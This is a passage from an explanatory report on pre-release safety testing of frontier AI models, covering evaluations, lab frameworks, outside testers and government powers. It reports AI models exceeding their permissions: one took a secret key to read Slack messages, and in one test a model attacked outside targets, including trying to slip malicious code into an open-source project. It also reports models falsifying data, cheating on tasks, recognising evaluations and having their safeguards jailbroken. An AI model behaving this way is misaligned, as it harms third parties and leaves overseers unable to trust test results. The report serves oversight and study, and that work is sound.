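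Even the GPT-5.4 results weren't a true pre-release forecast. The team finalized its predictions before looking at the real rates, but it had updated the software after GPT-5.4 came out. The sample also left out business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files.

The method's most important limit is sample size. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including even one, and a laboratory would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. The method therefore works well for finding common faults but is nearly useless for finding the rare disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

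Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The imitation was also fairly convincing. A judge model shown a real and a replayed version mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The serious cases included Astra taking a secret key from a running service, without permission, to read Slack messages. But OpenAI's staff don't use the model as the public does, and the card's revisions up to September 29 added no comparison with Astra's behaviour in real use.

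### From a cybersecurity test to a launch decision

Outsiders can see most clearly how a capability test leads to a decision in Astra's cybersecurity results. The Critical threshold covers the ability to attack well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI began with tests that take fewer resources and measure parts of this ability.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the code, a short description of the flaw, and the later repair, and gets five attempts at each flaw. A program checks each attempt for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any command the attacker chooses. If any attempt achieves full control, the flaw scores 100%. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs seen across all five attempts. The final result is the average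 score over all the flaws.

Astra got its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. One run shows why OpenAI suspected that test material had contaminated the training data. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through a different one it recalled from 2024. That took skill, but the reliance on recall makes the score a poor guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar software.

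OpenAI therefore also used tests the model couldn't have seen. These included the set of newly disclosed flaws and 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, almost all with flaws that nobody had yet made public. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

Even these results didn't settle whether Astra met the threshold, so OpenAI's experts had it try to attack widely used products. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer it. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to turn limited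 access to a well-protected operating system into higher privileges.

The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to produce working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two such successes in detail. The second is to carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, which doesn't require many successes. The decision to call Astra Critical therefore involved judgement as well as scores.

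OpenAI could still release Astra despite the label, because its leadership concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

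Readers can see why OpenAI considered Astra dangerous, but for this last step they mostly have to trust its view that the danger was under control. The card describes the safeguards at length but doesn't set a failure rate above which OpenAI would have held the model back. OpenAI has kept the full Safeguards Report internal, partly because its details could help attackers.

### What the safety frameworks require

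OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. In August 2026, the company had to work them out while building Astra. It was also preparing a new version of the framework that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

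Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping to make new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one year, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

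The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, even though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A laboratory can evidently hold a model back for a danger its framework doesn't list, but nobody could have predicted this decision from the thresholds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | July 2026 | September 2025 |
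| Thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misalignment, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| What prompts a new assessment | A frontier release, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | A report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Regular testing, or an exceptional gain in capability |
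| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |

Early versions of all three frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI planned a round of tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one tested would have gone through six rounds at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Later versions dropped these numbers and set no fixed testing frequency.

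A testing trigger based on computing power can miss a point release, because post-training may improve a model a lot with little extra computation. Requiring tests at fixed intervals solves that problem but can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company once finished three days late, explained that the extra time had improved its elicitation, and lengthened the interval to six months. Its current policy sets deadlines for Risk Reports, which assess all of its public models together, and lets the company decide when to run tests. If reports are six months apart, Anthropic could release about four models between them at its recent median of 42 days between launches.

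Anthropic must analyse a "significantly more capable" model separately at release, but it decides what counts as significant. A series of modest improvements might never qualify, although the next Risk Report would still have to cover the result. OpenAI's framework leaves similar room for judgement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI increasingly updates models without fully retraining them, so it runs automated tests that it can repeat quickly.

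Both companies test minor models but shorten the assessment by comparing them with stronger ones. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High ones. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 relied partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons are reasonable for dangerous abilities, provided that the safeguards are equally strong. They work less well for behaviour, since a weaker model can be less well aligned. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 didn't advance the company's capability frontier.

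Both frameworks also make some commitments depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy so that it could consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has some force, but every laboratory can use it at the same time to justify continuing. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

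Other companies promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, came last with 8%. DeepSeek and Moonshot weren't among the twelve companies that had published a framework.

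Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes a broken promise hard to prove. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores. However, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

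### Missing and late system cards

Without a system card, outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory followed its own process. Three launches in 2025 drew criticism because their cards were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, describing the first version as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card six weeks later.

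The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements are consistent only because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. Google's explanation had a similar weakness, since the public could already use the experimental version.

Practice at OpenAI and Anthropic had improved by late 2026. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day. It released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and added their results to the same document that day. Anthropic dated its cards for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to the day of launch, and it also provides one for Fable 5.2. New laws may explain some of the improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules.

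A card that is published on time can still contain mistakes. OpenAI had set up Astra's health tests incorrectly and didn't correct the scores until September 22, nineteen days after launch.

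## Outside testers and the time they are given

Laboratories also let outside organisations, most of them specialists, test some models before release. The nonprofit METR measures the length and difficulty of tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The nonprofit SecureBio tests biological knowledge and the safeguards around it, and the company Irregular tests hacking ability. Two government bodies, UK AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, also test models.

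Outside testers choose their own questions, so their results can differ a lot from a laboratory's. In OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. SecureBio used a different set of requests and found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of those it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had earlier pointed out that some of the answers a model gives when it should refuse are much riskier than others.

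For Astra, UK AISI built a new simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI also reused an older set of tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). In these tests, Astra worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and never took the chances it had to sabotage safety research.

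Most models get less outside attention than this. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists formal assessments of seven of the 42 main releases of 2026 counted above. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on two, though METR tested at least one more. Many of the 42 were cheaper versions of existing models, which arguably need less testing.

### Access, money and the right to publish

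Testers usually reach the model through an API, as customers do, but with extra privileges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to running it in OpenAI's Codex software, according to METR (2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company. Unlike ordinary users, companies that attacked Astra's safeguards could see which layer of the system had blocked each attempt.

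Access varies between testers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. But when Apollo tested Astra, it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens. Apollo Research has sought philanthropic funding. Its *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising and still wanted long-term donors who would each give at least $1 million on a recurring basis. A tester that refuses a laboratory's money is more independent, but it still needs the laboratory's permission to see an unreleased model.

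Testers also sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

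### The documented windows

A testing window is the number of days a tester has access to a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, so the entries are worth comparing with other sources where possible.

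METR's own accounts support two of the figures in the table. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, which matches the seven days in OpenAI's card. For GPT-5, METR reports access four weeks before release. This fits miclchen's timeline, in which METR received the first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, preliminary results followed on August 1, and the model launched on August 7. For o3, OpenAI's card gives 15 days, but METR's report gives three weeks. OpenAI and Apollo both give three days for GPT-6 Astra. The other figures rest on miclchen's quotations.

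| Model | Launch | Tester | Documented time | Weekdays (approximate) | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 | 55% to 75% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 | At most 25% |
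| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | At most 3 | At most 15% |

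Astra is the only model in the table from after May 2026. METR describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but doesn't say how long it lasted, and Apollo doesn't say how many days it had to test GPT-5.6 Sol or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Many laboratories and testers never publish the length of their testing periods, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

Every window in the table is shorter than 20 business days, the figure used in the last column. That minimum appears in two documents from 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods, and AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes it as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

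Astra is the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, so OpenAI can't justify giving testers less time with it by arguing that it isn't substantially novel. A laboratory could reasonably make that argument for a point release.

Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, or two thirds of Anthropic's median interval of 42 days between launches. A laboratory that held every model for that long could still release as often as before. But the seven laboratories together launched a model about every seven and a half days in 2026, so a tester who spent 28 days on each would be testing nearly four at once.

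### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second the following Monday. It launched the model on Thursday, February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

According to a passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo decided "to not provide any formal assessment" of the model at that stage. Apollo would have needed to develop further experiments to reach a conclusion, and it expected that to take significant time.

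Apollo already had tests for deception and sabotage but needed new ones, probably because of evaluation awareness. It had found strong signs of this in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier. In September 2026 it cited the same problem and its short testing window in concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If a model often recognises a test, repeating the test many times adds little evidence, and the tester has to design a better one.

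Apollo's decision left readers without a verdict for or against Opus 4.6. That was more useful than a hurried verdict, which they might have taken for approval. Anthropic launched the model anyway. Apollo's list of assessments includes no later Anthropic model.

### Whether competition has cut testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and that one thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

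The claim that competition has cut testing depends on four premises: that testers used to have longer, that the old and new tests are comparable, that shorter tests find less, and that competition caused the change.

OpenAI's outside testers had more time in the early years. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, although it didn't state how long each expert had access. Outside testers could attack successive versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024.

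Since then, some testing windows have grown and others have shrunk. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025, even though OpenAI was by then releasing flagship models about twice as often. METR's two or three weeks with o3 are also hard to reconcile with the "days" reported in the Financial Times, unless other testers got much less. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models better fits the claim that windows are shrinking, since it fell from six weekdays for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6 less than three months later.

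In 2022 OpenAI asked its experts to probe GPT-4 by hand, but much of today's testing is automatic. Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of a single simulated research task in three days with Astra, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. However, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had done its most demanding misuse tests, which require custom data, extra training and outside experts, only on older models. OpenAI has since run much more extensive biology tests on Astra, so this complaint may be out of date.

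There is good evidence that testers find more when they have a larger budget. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Testers who run out of time or tokens will tend to underestimate a model that improves in this way.

Too little testing time can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester without time for that review might have published the higher number.

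Testers can find some serious flaws quickly. UK AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed this, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. A schedule that allows enough time to find a flaw may not leave any to check the fix.

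The hardest premise to establish is that rivalry between laboratories shortens outside testing. Sources involved in the testing told the Financial Times that it did, and they were in a position to know. But Apollo got three days with Astra after OpenAI had spent the summer deliberately slowing the model's development over safety concerns. Evidently, a laboratory that is willing to delay a launch doesn't always give outsiders more time.

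Another explanation for short testing periods is that a near-final model exists only near the end of development. If a laboratory keeps improving a model until a week before launch, outsiders can't test the final version for a month unless the laboratory delays the launch. Competition gives laboratories more reason not to delay, so it probably contributes to short testing periods. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that testing time has fallen steadily as competition has intensified.

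### The replies

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told the Financial Times that automation had let the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a fair answer for existing tests, which software can run overnight. Automation doesn't help with the problem Apollo had with Opus 4.6, where people first had to work out what to test and how.

A second defence is that each new model now differs less from the previous one. Apollo could assess GPT-5.4 partly by comparing it with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, and found similarly low rates of deception and sabotage. This is a good reason for shorter tests of point releases, provided someone occasionally does a full assessment to catch small changes that have added up.

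Laboratories can also give testers earlier checkpoints. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, and finished two weeks before the launch, early enough for OpenAI to act on the results. However, the model can change after such a test. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that relying on checkpoints was bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The sensible arrangement is a long test of an early checkpoint followed by a short test of the final version. Three days might be enough for the short test, since it would only check for changes.

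### What testers were complaining about in July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one rate-limited connection, so they soon reached their usage caps.

Usage caps matter most when a tester is looking for rare behaviour. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of its research task, or 0.17%. With a limit of 100 runs, Apollo would have had only about a 16% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.9983^100). Apollo could measure such a low rate because OpenAI gave it unusually fast access for two of its three days.

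Testers also complained about costs. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier laboratory suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which was a strange suggestion around the time OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

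Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. Because companies choose whether to give access, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who asks for another two weeks, or publishes an embarrassing result, risks losing access to the next model. Chan didn't give an example of a laboratory punishing a tester, but testers have an incentive to avoid displeasing laboratories even if none has ever done so.

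### Embedded evaluators

Giving testers more time before release wouldn't solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testers with only API access also can't see whether a company monitors all its internal systems or how it responds to warning signs.

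Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with ongoing access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having them and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

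Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR's six-person team uses company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

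METR published its results three weeks later, after seeing a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

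METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that readers can't see the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the removals and to describe how much its findings depended on the removed evidence. This is better than no disclosure, but the public now has to trust METR on points where it previously had to trust Anthropic.

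OpenAI's programme is more limited. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study.

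Apollo's term is the longest made public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, compared with the three days Apollo had for Astra. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

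Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a shorter assignment. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

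Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because embedded evaluators are supposed to help with the risks that arise before release. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for extra access, and Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

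None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

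## Governments in the release process

A government can have four powers over a model's release: to be told about it, to test the model beforehand, to delay or block the launch, and to force the model's withdrawal afterwards. At the end of 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required laboratories to get approval before launching a model, and governments mostly tested models only with the laboratories' consent. However, the US government had used export law to force Claude Fable 5 off the market.

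| Law or agreement | Be told | Test before release | Delay or block | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | By consent | By consent | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | By consent | By consent, for up to 30 days | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by launch day | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, by launch day | No | No | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Possibly, by requiring a licence | Used once, on disputed authority |
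| EU AI Act | Yes, often months ahead | Mainly after release | No approval needed | Yes |
| UK AISI's arrangements | By consent | By consent | No | No |

### Testing by consent in the United States

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta was not among the five companies. Laboratories often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests.

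CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. If the count began with the 2024 agreements, that is about two a month. The seven laboratories in the table of main releases launched about four models a month in 2026, so CAISI would have to evaluate models faster or leave some out.

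*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, adds a second channel, limited to hacking ability. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, create a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold, and the NSA's director decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

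The 30 days are counted back from the date partners get access, which may be well before the public launch. If partners get a model three weeks before everyone else, the government could see it 51 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can launch before the testers finish (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A model that is dangerous in biology but weak at hacking would presumably fall outside the order.

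The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Outsiders therefore don't know the threshold, who counts as a trusted partner, or what happens if a test goes badly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 they agreed with the administration to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White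 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Accord is nonbinding and concerns how companies supervise themselves, so it gives the government none of the four powers. An auditor could still discover that a laboratory had skipped its own tests.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose safety information. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its most extensive requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators in that assessment.

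A laboratory can publish that report on launch day, so the law gives California no time to react. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Because these summaries cover internal use, SB 53 is one of the few laws that apply to a model before its release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies worth about $1 trillion.

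New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar publication duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

Several bills in Congress would go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions one that would require certain models to be evaluated before release, though a developer could still release a model that failed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, which also describes two rival proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None of these bills had become law by early December. Amodei's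 proposed waiting period would instead restrict a company's own use of a new model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

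Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei argued in calls with the administration that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model.

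The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

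Several people have given the government's reasons, and their accounts don't fully match. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business quoted a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls on its latest models, while a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it.

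In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. CAISI's assessment isn't public, but if it judged the model too risky, that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

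Based on what is known, the jailbreak was a poor reason for an emergency withdrawal. Its importance depends on what it let users do that they couldn't already do. Officials told Fox Business that it gave users the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models and the task, while the officials offered no comparable evidence in public.

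Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Some users complained that the restored model was worse.

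Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. An agreed scale might have given both sides a better basis for their discussion that Friday, when they argued over whether the bypass was "narrow".

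#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The tool is old, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

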